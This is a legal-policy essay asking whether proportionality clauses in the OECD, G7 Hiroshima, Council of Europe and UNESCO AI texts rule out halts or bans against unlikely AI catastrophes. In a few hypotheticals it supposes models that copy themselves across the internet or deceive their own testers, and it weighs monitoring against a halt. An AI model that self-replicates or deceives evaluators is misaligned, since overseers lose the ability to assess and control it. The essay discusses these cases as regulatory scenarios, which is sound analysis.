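# Proportionality clauses in international AI instruments: do they rule out strong precaution against unlikely catastrophes?

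## Proportionality, precaution and the question between them

Proportionality is a principle of public law under which a government may burden people and firms only as far as its aim requires. It is best developed in European Union law, where every measure the Union takes must satisfy it. Laws and international agreements on artificial intelligence also use the term, or a similar one such as "commensurate", to tie a developer's duties to the danger of what it builds.

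The precautionary principle developed mainly in environmental law. It allows governments to guard against serious or irreversible harm before scientists have established that the harm will occur.

Proportionality and precaution may conflict over the risk that advanced AI could kill very many people, or everyone. Some researchers think this could happen, though most of them do not call it likely. A government that took their warning seriously might want to stop certain work altogether. People disagree about whether a commitment to proportionality would forbid that, partly because they use the word "proportionality" to mean different things.

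### Three uses of one word

In EU law, proportionality is a test of whether the government's own acts go too far. Its treaty basis is Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the Union may do no more than "is necessary to achieve the objectives" of its treaties. The test applies to lawmakers and regulators, and it protects the people who have to obey their rules.

Proportionality can also mean that the duties of developers and users should grow with risk. Recital 26, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act, calls for rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". *Risk levels*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives everyday examples of AI uses that face few rules or none, such as spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games. Under Recital 26, the same approach also requires prohibiting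 some AI practices outright, so a ban can be proportionate. The recital leaves open when a terrible but improbable harm would justify one.

Proportionality can also refer to the size of the firm. Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and so on. A company may fit these procedures to its size, and the paragraph allowing this, as EU lawmakers amended it in 2026, names small and medium-sized firms and start-ups in particular. Whatever its size, the company must keep the rigour and protection that compliance requires. This sense of proportionality matters least for the question of a halt, because the severity of a catastrophe does not depend on the size of the company that causes it.

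In practice the three ideas overlap. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine when a regulator may require a developer to run a given safety test on a model. Some of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. In their account, a regulator applying the EU test has to consider how risky the model seems and how large the company is, so the EU test includes the other two ideas. Distinguishing the three is still useful, because someone who calls a ban "disproportionate" may mean that it fails a legal test or that the danger is too small to justify it, and answering one objection may not answer the other.

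### The test, step by step

The treaty refers only to what is necessary. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed the fuller proportionality test in its judgments, drawing on the administrative law of the member states. Lawyers usually divide the test into three steps.

Suppose a car has hit a child on the street outside a primary school. To prevent another accident, the town council proposes closing the street to cars for half an hour at each end of the school day.

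The council's measure must be suitable, meaning it must serve the aim at least to some degree. Closing the street passes this test because it removes the cars that could hit people. A poster in the town hall probably would not pass. Mougan and colleagues describe this step as a minimum level of effectiveness and add that the authority must pursue its aim consistently, so closing the street only on Mondays would be hard to defend.

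The measure must also be necessary, which means that no gentler measure would work equally well. If residents propose a crossing guard who would keep the children exactly as safe, the council has to choose the guard. But if the guard would prevent most accidents and the closure nearly all of them, the closure passes this test. Mougan and colleagues use the old image of the sledgehammer and the nut, which is a little misleading because a sledgehammer fails the test only if a nutcracker would also have opened the nut.

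Much therefore depends on the goal the council chose before anyone compared measures. The guard may be enough if the council wants accidents to be rare, but not if it has decided that no child should be hit again. EU lawyers call such a goal the level of protection, meaning the amount of risk that a public authority decides its society should bear. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its guidelines on the precautionary principle in 2000, it wrote that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. The guidelines, in a passage reproduced in *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service, describe judging what risk is acceptable as "an entirely political responsibility". On this view, politicians choose the level of protection and the law examines the measures used to reach it.

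The last step is balancing, which weighs a measure's burdens against its benefits. A half-hour detour twice a day is a small burden compared with the benefit of a safe street. Closing the only road to the hospital would be too great a burden, even if no other measure protected the children equally well.

Lawyers word this step differently. In *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, a measure's benefit has to exceed the harm it causes. For Mougan and colleagues, a measure fails if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Both wordings give the same answer on the hospital road. But if nobody can tell whether the benefit or the burden is greater because the benefit cannot be proved, the measure fails under the glossary's wording and stands under the other. That is the ordinary situation when the probability of a harm is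 unknown, so the choice of wording could decide the case before any evidence comes in. The Court of Justice has not made this easier, because it often leaves balancing out of its formula and takes it up when a party argues the point.

### Small chances and unknown chances

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. The usual method is to multiply them, which treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths the same as one certain death. Many people would feel that these are very different threats to a town, and the definition does not require regulators to multiply.

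Multiplying probability by severity also requires an estimate of each. The chance that a particular house will burn down this year is small, but insurers can estimate it well because they have long records of house fires. There is no such record for human extinction through AI, because it has never happened and no one would survive to record it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), reports that scientists disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe but generally agree that it is not zero. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is useful evidence of what researchers believe, but that share could double without any change in the danger. The paper also notes that most of the experts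 who give these warnings do not call the outcome probable. They say that the risk is unclear and cannot be discounted for that reason.

Some of the danger comes from AI systems that do not exist yet. According to Druzin and colleagues, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 was meant to reduce catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any yet known.

Low and unknown probabilities are easily confused, but they put a regulator in different positions. If a harm has a known one-in-a-million chance, the regulator can multiply that chance by the harm's severity, whatever one thinks of the result. If the chance is unknown, the regulator can't make that calculation, and duties scaled to risk have no definite level. One solution, from *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, is to fit duties to the severity and *uncertainty* of a risk, so that greater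 uncertainty would presumably mean heavier duties. The term "low-probability catastrophe" has to cover harm to very many people, or to humanity as a whole, whether its probability is small or can be neither estimated nor called negligible.

### Precaution and its costs

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It provides that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

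Under this rule, a government may not delay action against a serious threat on the ground that proof is lacking. The rule does not prescribe which measure to take or exclude other reasons for waiting. Druzin and colleagues read the principle more broadly. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law, that it extends beyond the environment to any threat to humanity's existence, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate AI. They concede that lawyers still debate its exact scope.

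The declaration does not define "cost-effective". Economists generally use the term for the cheapest way of reaching a fixed goal. That is close to the necessity step, and on that reading Principle 15 could support a very expensive halt if nothing cheaper gave the same safety. In everyday speech, the term means something more like "worth the money". That reading brings in balancing, or even cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a measure's expected gains and losses on one scale, usually money. Someone would then have to show that the halt is worth what it costs, which seems hard to do without a probability for the catastrophe.

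Whichever reading is right, the most famous form of the precautionary principle already includes a condition about cost. So do the European Commission's guidelines, under which officials should examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. Precaution in these forms therefore takes costs into account, as proportionality does.

In EU law, public authorities have to respect both proportionality and precaution. Mougan and colleagues suggest a way to do this for safety tests, in which the regulator starts with cheap tests and moves to more demanding ones until it has adequate confidence in its estimate of the risk. The regulator would give considerable weight to reaching that confidence when judging whether a test is proportionate. This seems sensible, but it settles only how much testing to require, and a company can usually keep working while it tests.

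### Why a catastrophe is the hard case

A strong precautionary measure is a halt, a ban, or a rule that nothing may proceed until its developer has shown it to be safe. In March 2023 an open letter called for a halt, a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI, but no pause followed. Unlike a halt, a rule that requires developers to show safety shifts the burden of proof. Normally the authority has to show that a product is dangerous, but under this rule the developer has to show that it is safe, and loses if the evidence is thin.

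EU law allows measures of this general kind. The Commission's guidelines let an authority make someone responsible for producing the scientific evidence, and EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, gives stopping distribution and withdrawing products from the market as examples of what precaution can justify. But with a suspect food additive, the authority can withdraw the product, wait a few years for scientists to study it, and then confirm or lift the ban, so the evidence arrives in time to correct a mistake in either direction.

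A low-probability catastrophe does not allow for this. The losses from a halt are immediate and visible. Investors lose money, engineers lose their work, and patients wait longer for a drug that AI might have helped to find. These people know who they are and can hire lawyers, while the people the halt would save do not know who they are, or whether they needed saving. If no catastrophe follows, the outcome looks the same whether the halt prevented one or was unnecessary.

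Irreversibility, however, is a strong reason for precaution, because a government can lift a mistaken halt but cannot undo an extinction it permitted by mistake. A needless pause can also do irreversible harm if patients die during it, but on a much smaller scale than an extinction.

Each step of the proportionality test is harder to apply to a halt meant to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. The halt may not be suitable, because the danger may not fall if one country stops and the others carry on. Necessity requires someone to judge whether strict testing would work as well as a halt against an event that has never occurred. Balancing weighs a heavy and fairly certain burden against a benefit of unknown probability. An official who wants solid evidence at every step will find that most of it concerns the burden.

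That difficulty has produced two claims that are easy to confuse. The exclusion claim is that proportionality clauses rule out strong precautionary measures against low-probability catastrophes, so a government that accepts such a clause has given up the option of a halt. The weaker tilt claim is that the clauses allow such measures but make them harder to justify than inaction. A single lawful halt to guard against an unlikely catastrophe would refute the exclusion claim. Even many such halts might not refute the tilt claim, because it concerns how much a government has to prove. If a government cannot obtain that proof, the tilt has the same effect as a prohibition.

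Those who think the clauses favour permission argue that a ban requires evidence of serious and probable harm, which speculation about a catastrophe cannot provide. Defenders of strong precaution reply that, under the law, a halt must be proportionate to the level of protection a society has chosen, so a society that accepts almost no risk of extinction can justify one. Other critics think the weighing already errs toward restriction, because rule-makers list the harms of AI but leave out its benefits, including those lost when people use it too little.

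## What the international AI texts actually say

Both claims depend on what should be proportionate to what under a clause, and on whom the clause applies to. The OECD, the G7 group of large industrial democracies, the Council of Europe and UNESCO have all adopted relevant AI texts. Only the Council of Europe's text is a treaty. The others are voluntary, which limits how much they could rule out, though a government that has signed up to a principle can expect its critics to quote it.

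### "Unreasonable" risks in the OECD Recommendation

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD Council revised the text in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 to take account of generative AI, among other things.

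The OECD can issue binding Decisions, but its AI text is a Recommendation, which creates no legal duty. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the other adherents expect them to do their best to carry it out. The Recommendation also addresses "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in the lifecycle of an AI system, including people who only operate one.

The word "proportionate" does not appear in the OECD AI Principles. In several places, the standard is instead what is "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. This lets a hospital and a games studio do different things, but it leaves open which features of the context count. A developer could cite the danger of the system or the cost of the safeguard as part of the context.

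The clause on risk management is more definite. AI actors should manage risks "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act", which scales the duty mainly to the actor's position. If a two-person start-up adapts a model that a large laboratory trained, the laboratory has the greater duty because only it can inspect the training data. This seems the right place to put the burden for a catastrophe, because only a handful of developers can build the most capable models. But the clause does not specify how far they should go to prevent one.

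The most important words for a halt are "unreasonable" and "undue". AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", and people should be able to shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm". Neither word refers explicitly to benefits, but both can be read as allowing for them, because people who call a risk unreasonable are often comparing it with what they would lose by avoiding it.

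In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put that comparison into a formula. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing €500 billion of damage, so that P × L is €500 million. On Hand's formula, releasing the model is careless if keeping it off the market would cost €100 million, but acceptable if the model is useful enough that keeping it off the market would cost €1 billion.

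"Unreasonable" can also mean "more than anyone should accept". An airline that flies with a cracked wing takes an unreasonable risk, however much its passengers benefit from the trip. The Recommendation does not specify which meaning it intends, but the surrounding text favours the one that takes benefits into account. The preamble calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and the part for governments asks them to help trustworthy systems move from research into use and to adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition". But the OECD also asks governments to follow this part consistently with the safety principles, so a government could not cite innovation as a reason to ignore them.

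The shutdown provision, added in the 2024 revision, is the closest the text comes to a strong precautionary measure. It applies when a system risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour", even if nobody has shown that harm is likely. But it covers only the ability to override, repair or retire an existing system. The Recommendation neither requires governments to stop companies from building new systems nor forbids them from doing so.

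### What the G7 called "not acceptable"

The G7 leaders went further on 30 October 2023, when they adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Both texts build on the OECD principles and address organisations that develop the most advanced AI, whether companies, universities or public bodies. The leaders offered the code as "voluntary guidance".

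The scaling clause is in the Guiding Principles. The leaders call on organisations to follow eleven principles, on matters such as testing, incident reporting and security, "commensurate to the risks", so a company with a more dangerous model should test it harder and guard it better. The clause covers what companies should do and does not limit what a government may demand, including a halt. The leaders presented the principles as something for organisations to follow while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and added that each jurisdiction may take its own approach.

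A sentence shortly before that clause states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in a way that undermines democratic values, facilitates terrorism or poses "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights", among other things, because this is "not acceptable". The sentence before it mentions "the opportunities of innovation", but the prohibition itself has no sliding scale and makes no exception for systems that are useful enough.

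The eleven principles do not seem to spell out everything the leaders asked for. None of them forbids building a system, so if they exhausted the prohibition that comes before them, it would prohibit nothing. The opposing reading relies on the word "Specifically" at the start of the scaling clause. That word may mean that the principles spell out everything before them, so that a company which tests and mitigates in line with the risk has done all that was asked.

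The prohibition's weakness is that it gives no number or method for deciding whether a risk is "substantial". Most readers would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people a substantial risk. But "a substantial chance" can also mean a high probability, so a developer who puts extinction at one in a million could say in good faith that the risk is not substantial. The first of the eleven principles adds to the confusion by making it an aim of testing that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". If a system is useful enough, its risk could be substantial but still reasonable, so the system would be prohibited even though it met the aim of the testing.

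The Code of Conduct has the same scaling clause and the same prohibition, and it lists the dangers that developers should test for. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction, set off by a single event, that does serious harm to a whole city, community or field of activity. So the G7 leaders did consider unusual and severe harms, but the largest they described would affect a city rather than humanity as a whole.

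The list mentions benefits only once, in the item on offensive cyber capabilities, where developers should bear in mind that the same abilities may have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include". The item on weapons of mass destruction lacks even this small amount of balancing. The single mention suggests that the drafters knew how to write benefits into a risk clause, though they usually did not. Under the code, developers should also publish the results of tests on a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A model can fail such a test, but the code does not spell out what should happen then.

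### What the G7 softened

An earlier version, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, already contained the phrase "commensurate to the risks" and the line about substantial risks. Other wording became weaker in the final text.

The draft said organisations should not develop or deploy "advanced AI systems that" do any of the listed things. The final principles say they should not develop or deploy systems "in a way that" does them. The draft wording means not building such a system at all, while the final wording lets a company answer that it will build the same system more carefully. The draft was therefore the better text for someone who wants to stop a dangerous line of work. The edit was rough, however, and some of the older meaning remains because later items in the sentence ("are particularly harmful", "are thus not acceptable")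 still read as descriptions of systems.

The draft also listed systems that "violate human rights" among the unacceptable ones, and the final text does not. The final text also dropped a duty on developers to put safeguards on data that "could result in harmful model capabilities". This was the only line in the draft that would have applied to training in order to prevent a dangerous ability from arising, for instance by keeping certain biological data out. The replacement covers personal data, intellectual property and bias, and organisations "are encouraged" to act where the draft said they "should commit" to doing so.

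Several edits to the draft added room for judgement. Processes for managing risk throughout a system's life now apply "where feasible", and labelling of AI-generated content applies "where technically feasible". The draft already qualified the list of principles as a whole with "commensurate to the level of risk". The final text repeats the phrase in the second principle, on how organisations use AI systems and monitor them after release.

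Not every edit fits a pattern. In the principles, states must "promote" respect for human rights where the draft had "ensure", which seems weaker, but the Code of Conduct, adopted the same day, still has "ensure". Some changes strengthened the text, such as the addition of evaluation reports to the information that developers should share.

The G7 later extended the scheme beyond developers. Under the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, everyone in the chain should apply the eleven principles "when and as relevant and appropriate", with regard to their capacity and role. The OECD likewise scales its expectations by an actor's position. The list for all actors omits the sentence about unacceptable risks, which is in the original principles.

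### Severity and probability in a treaty

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with a larger membership.

Article 1(2) requires states to take measures to carry out the Convention. Under its proportionality clause, these must be "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because the clause governs states' own measures, it is a better candidate than anything from the OECD or the G7 for ruling out strong precaution against unlikely catastrophes. A state might argue that an improbable harm calls for a mild measure.

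The wording gives limited support to that argument. The Convention lists severity alongside probability and has no rule for combining them. Article 56(2)(d) of the EU's AI Act uses the same two factors for managing the risks of the most capable models. The Convention's requirement to grade measures is also conditional. The equally authentic French version reads "si nécessaire" ("if necessary"), so a state could conclude that a single strict rule for everyone is the right measure. The clause also doesn't mention the cost of a measure or the benefits of the technology.

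The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) lets states consider AI's benefits. Under the report, Article 1(2) leaves each state to decide "how to balance the relevant competing interests in each sphere" while ensuring the protection of human rights. States may also keep burdens "proportionate to the risks". Their risk assessments "can, where appropriate," take account of projected benefits for society as a whole, whereas they should take account of the duration and reversibility of harm. The report may help readers to understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it, so a state could decline to weigh benefits at all and still comply.

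An early draft of the Council of Europe treaty's preamble called for respect for human rights "while taking into due account various economic, security and other interests" in AI. The final preamble omits that phrase, although it does mention harnessing AI's benefits. The competing interests now appear in the report instead of the binding text, so they carry less weight.

### The duty to consider a ban

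Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which has no counterpart in the OECD or G7 texts, requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The same article has a clause on severity and probability, so the negotiators did not think that grading measures by those factors ruled out bans. The claim that proportionality rules out strong precaution is therefore hard to sustain for this treaty.

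The duty is modest, though. A state must assess the need for a ban but may decide against one, and it judges for itself whether a use is incompatible with human rights. A stronger draft of 18 December 2023 would have obliged states to take whatever legislative or other measures were required "to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" (Council of Europe, 2023). The whole article was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed. By 20 March 2024, when the ministers' deputies agreed to send the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the organisation's parliamentary assembly, the article required states only to assess the need for a moratorium or ban.

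The factors that the article had states take into account also changed over the same winter, from the "severity, duration and reversibility" of harm in December to "severity and probability" by March. This matters for unlikely catastrophes. Extinction would rank as high as any harm on all three of the December factors, but low on probability. The negotiators may only have wanted to match Article 1(2), which already paired severity with probability in the December draft. The final list includes probability and leaves reversibility to the explanatory report.

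The report also advises states on when to ban a use of AI. "Given their gravity", moratoria and bans are options that states should consider only where a use poses an "unacceptable risk". States may first look at whether other measures could reduce the risk, and they should set up a review so that they can lift the ban later, for example once someone has found a safeguard. This resembles the necessity step of the EU test, with a review clause added. The drafters set no minimum probability for an unacceptable risk and did not ask states to count the benefits they would lose. Still, they put conditions on banning a use and none on deciding not to ban it. This is the kind of asymmetry the tilt claim describes, although the commentary is not binding.

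Under Article 22 of the Council of Europe's Convention, nothing in the treaty may be interpreted as limiting a party's power to grant "a wider measure of protection". The treaty sets a minimum, so one party could not use the grading clause to argue that another had protected its people too much. There is also no court to hear that argument, because under Article 29 the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. If a halt did fail for being disproportionate, it would be under some other law, such as the EU's general proportionality test or a national constitution.

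### What the treaty leaves out

The Convention does not cover national defence or research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government that stopped the training of a new, more powerful model would therefore mostly be acting outside the treaty's scope.

There is an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test from which a dangerous system might escape would arguably qualify, since the right to life is a human right, and this would bring some laboratory work back within scope. Even then, Article 16(4) would fit such work poorly, because it refers to banning "certain uses" and a model still in training has no users.

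The treaty is looser still for private companies. Each state must address the risks they create, but it may choose between applying the Convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch government's treaty database, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so the relevant rules for companies on the European market are in EU law.

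The Convention is also not yet in force. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Overheid.nl lists no other ratification and no date of entry into force. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states, and the treaty would then take effect after at least three more months. No EU country has signed under its own name, so those ratifications would have to come from states such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Until the treaty is in force, its clauses on grading and on bans impose no specific obligations on anyone.

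### UNESCO turns the test on the user

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted on 23 November 2021, is not legally binding on states. The Council of Europe's drafters list it among the texts they took into account, but its idea of proportionality differs from theirs.

Under UNESCO's principle of "Proportionality and Do No Harm", nothing done in the life of an AI system should go beyond what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to justify that choice and show that the method is appropriate and proportional to the aim and does not violate human rights. In the school street example, the EU test requires the council to show that closing the road does not go too far, whereas UNESCO's version would require the driver to show that the journey needs a car.

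UNESCO's principle puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to go ahead, as advocates of strong precaution want. Someone could use it against a developer of very general models. If the aim is to find new medicines, and a narrower chemistry system would find them just as well, then the general system goes beyond what is necessary. This argument has some force, but it strains the text. The principle suits a hospital or ministry choosing a tool for a known task. The developer of a general-purpose model does not have one task in mind, and could cite a legitimate aim for almost any model.

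UNESCO's principle also calls for risk assessment and preventive measures wherever harm to people, society or the environment is possible. Because the harm need only be possible, a low probability would not be a reason to do nothing, and this passage does not call for weighing the harm against benefits. But it does not specify any measures, so a government could meet it with testing requirements as easily as with a ban. UNESCO recommended outright against two uses, social scoring and mass surveillance. Both cause harms that people can already observe, so these recommendations give little guidance on how UNESCO would treat a speculative harm.

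### Two different demands

| Text | Addressed to | Legal force | What is scaled to what | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Governments and AI actors | Political commitment | Risk management to role, context and ability to act | No duty to weigh them, but "unreasonable" and "undue" leave room |
| Hiroshima principles and code (2023) | Organisations that develop or use the most advanced AI | Voluntary | Effort to risk, with "substantial risks" ruled out separately | A factor only for cyber capabilities |
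| Council of Europe Convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Binding once in force | State measures to severity and probability of harm | No duty to weigh them; the explanatory report allows it |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Mainly member states | Not binding | Use of AI to the legitimate aim it serves | Count only through the aim |

The last two columns describe separate demands, which people often treat as one when they argue about "proportionate" AI rules. Suppose a model that writes advertisements and a model that designs antibiotics carry the same risk of helping someone make a dangerous virus. A rule that scales duties to risk treats them alike, but a rule that balances burdens against benefits may treat them very differently, because stopping the antibiotic model leads to more deaths than stopping the advertising model.

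Most of the clauses here are of the scaling kind. None of the four texts requires anyone to weigh a system's benefits before restricting it. Benefits come in only through two adjectives that can be read broadly, one item in a list of cyber risks and an optional remark in a commentary. A company that opposes a halt because AI will cure diseases may have a good argument, but the phrase "commensurate to the risks" does not support it.

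Scaling measures to risk also creates a difficulty for advocates of a halt. The strictest measure can be a ban, as Article 16(4) of the Convention shows, but someone first has to assess how great the danger is. The texts that specify what to measure list severity and probability, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe.

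## The case that the clauses favour permission

People who think that proportionality favours permission worry that strict duties may never be imposed if they depend on an estimate that nobody can make. Most of these people are legal scholars and human rights campaigners, and few speak for companies. The scholars and campaigners want stricter rules and think that the EU's risk-based approach makes such rules hard to obtain.

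They usually write about risk regulation, meaning laws for assessing and reducing a technology's dangers, and they mostly have in mind harms such as biased hiring software. Applying their arguments to the clauses in the OECD, G7 and Council of Europe texts takes one inference, and applying them to extinction takes another.

Dunn and De Gregorio (2022) come closest to discussing proportionality itself, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. They borrow a contrast from the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule. Under a precautionary approach, a government keeps a new technology out until someone shows it to be safe. Under an "optimizing" approach, it looks for the precautions that make the most sense given their costs and benefits. Dunn and De Gregorio think the EU's digital laws resemble the optimizing approach, and they treat proportionality as the goal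 those laws share.

This gives the exclusion claim only limited support. A rule that keeps technology out until someone proves it safe is a strong precautionary measure, but a requirement to optimize excludes a halt only if it is automatic, meaning adopted without comparing it with alternatives. A government that does compare them might conclude that a halt is the best precaution against extinction.

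### Who has to give reasons

The EU proportionality test applies to measures. If a regulator stops a company from training a model that might learn to copy itself across the internet, the company can challenge the order in court, and the regulator has to show that it was suitable, necessary and not excessive. If the regulator lets the training go ahead, there is usually no measure for a court to examine, so the regulator doesn't have to defend that decision, even though it could also be a mistake.

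*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski 2023) finds a similar attitude in the history of risk regulation. It calls the draft AI Act a "clear descendant" of a style of regulation that began with the Hampton Report, a 2005 review of how British regulators inspect firms. The report recommended that regulators support economic growth and intervene only where they saw "a clear case for protection". There may be no clear case for protection against an unlikely catastrophe until it is too late to intervene.

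However, Kaminski argues only that the practice of sorting activities by risk and concentrating effort on the most dangerous passed from Hampton to the AI Act. She does not argue that the EU also adopted the rule about a clear case, so the claim that the AI clauses contain the same presumption is an inference.

Kaminski also describes scholars who define risk regulation more narrowly, as a system in which officials must know and measure a harm before they restrict or ban anything. If proportionality meant that, the clauses would rule out strong precaution against extinction through AI, because nobody can measure its probability. But none of the international texts imposes this condition, and the Council of Europe's treaty requires states to consider bans.

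The law can also make the developer give the reasons. Kaminski points out that American regulators already do this for medicines and nuclear reactors, which they must find safe enough before anyone may put them into use. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published by the digital rights organisation Access Now in February 2021, proposed something similar for AI. Anyone who wanted to develop or deploy a system, in any field, would first have to show through an impact assessment that it did not violate human rights.

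Officials sometimes have to justify inaction too. The European Commission's guidelines on precaution require officials to assess the consequences of doing nothing, and Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to act from the right to life. But a company challenging a halt will usually find it easier to get into court than a citizen who wants one. That difference supports only the claim that the clauses tilt towards permission.

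### Who bears the cost

A company can calculate what a halt would cost it and put the figure in a court filing. The people the halt would protect are in a weaker position, even when they have more to lose in total.

Suppose a halt would cost one company €2 billion and remove a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. The halt would save 8,000 lives on average, which at €3 million a life is worth €24 billion, or twelve times the cost. But each person's share of that benefit is only €3, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, while the company could sensibly spend millions fighting the halt.

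Kaminski calls this a collective action problem because the risks fall on whole populations, and individuals find it hard to organise. Kolt (2024) adds that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the harms their technology causes to society, and that the leading laboratories are under pressure to outpace one another. So the companies that know most about the danger have weak reasons to act on it. Kolt rightly considers this a clear argument for regulation, but it also helps explain why resistance to regulation is so well organised.

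The difficulty of measuring the harm makes the imbalance worse. Kaminski warns that when analysts multiply probability by severity, harms they can count tend to take precedence over harms they can't. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who noted that America's nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks, saying that nobody could quantify the risk. In effect, the regulator treated an unknown number as zero. If an official treated the invented one-in-a-million chance above as zero, the calculation would lose the €24 billion and keep the company's €2 billion.

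If officials always treated unknown probabilities as zero, they could never justify a halt, and the clauses would in effect rule out strong precaution. But the law does not require this bad habit. Kaminski notes that some risk regulation relies on qualitative judgement and that not every institution dismisses risks it cannot quantify. The Council of Europe's treaty, for instance, lists probability and severity without requiring figures.

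The rest of the problem has more to do with politics than with proportionality. Companies would be just as rich, and the public just as scattered, if no AI text mentioned proportionality. The EU test adds a legal setting in which a company's precise figures are weighed against a vague fear, which favours the company but doesn't decide the outcome. The people who would benefit from AI, such as future patients, are scattered too, so the advantage goes to companies rather than to everyone who would lose from a halt.

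### The gentler measure that nobody can test

A halt is open to challenge under the necessity test because a less restrictive measure is nearly always available. For example, a company can offer to monitor its model, publish reports and switch the model off if something goes wrong.

EU lawmakers have mostly settled for measures of this kind, according to *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026). In fields such as food safety and the environment, officials facing scientific uncertainty have leaned towards stricter measures, including product bans. In data protection, online platforms and AI, the usual remedies are corrections such as bias monitoring, changes to content moderation and transparency reports, "rather than outright bans". Access Now made a similar complaint in 2021, arguing that calling something a risk encourages people to think safeguards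 could reduce it, even where none would work.

Suppose a regulator wants to halt work on a model that might deceive its own testers, and the company offers round-the-clock monitoring instead. Nobody can safely test whether monitoring prevents a catastrophe as reliably as a halt, because a failed test would result in the catastrophe. If a judge assumes that the two work equally well anyway, the halt is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The same reasoning would make every halt unlawful, so this is the best support for the claim that proportionality clauses exclude strong precaution.

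No author makes this argument about the AI clauses. It is an inference from the logic of the necessity step and from the remedies that Vargas and De Gregorio describe. Those remedies are weak evidence of what the law permits, because lawmakers chose them and no court forced them to. Lawmakers may have chosen monitoring because it suited the harms they had in mind, since a company can correct a biased algorithm after someone discovers the bias.

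The argument also depends on the judge's assumption, which the test does not require. Monitoring can only react to warning signs, so it protects less than stopping the work if the first sign comes too late. Even for ordinary digital harms, Vargas and De Gregorio warn that serious interference with fundamental rights can happen before regulators enforce the rules.

If a regulator must prove that monitoring would fail, or a company must prove that it would succeed, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. How EU courts have divided that burden therefore matters a great deal.

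Kaminski finds that AI laws make little use of conditional licences, compulsory kill switches or fixed thresholds at which a system must shut down. All of these restrict a company less than a ban, so regulators looking for a gentler measure are not limited to transparency requirements.

### Light duties and missing evidence

Duties scaled to risk depend on an estimate of that risk, and the estimate depends partly on evidence that the duties produce. Suppose a regulator requires expensive tests only for models with at least a 1% chance of giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon. It estimates the chance at 0.5% for each of 200 smaller models. By that estimate, about one of the 200 should be dangerous, but none of them has to be tested. A year later there is still no evidence against any of them, so the estimate stays at 0.5%.

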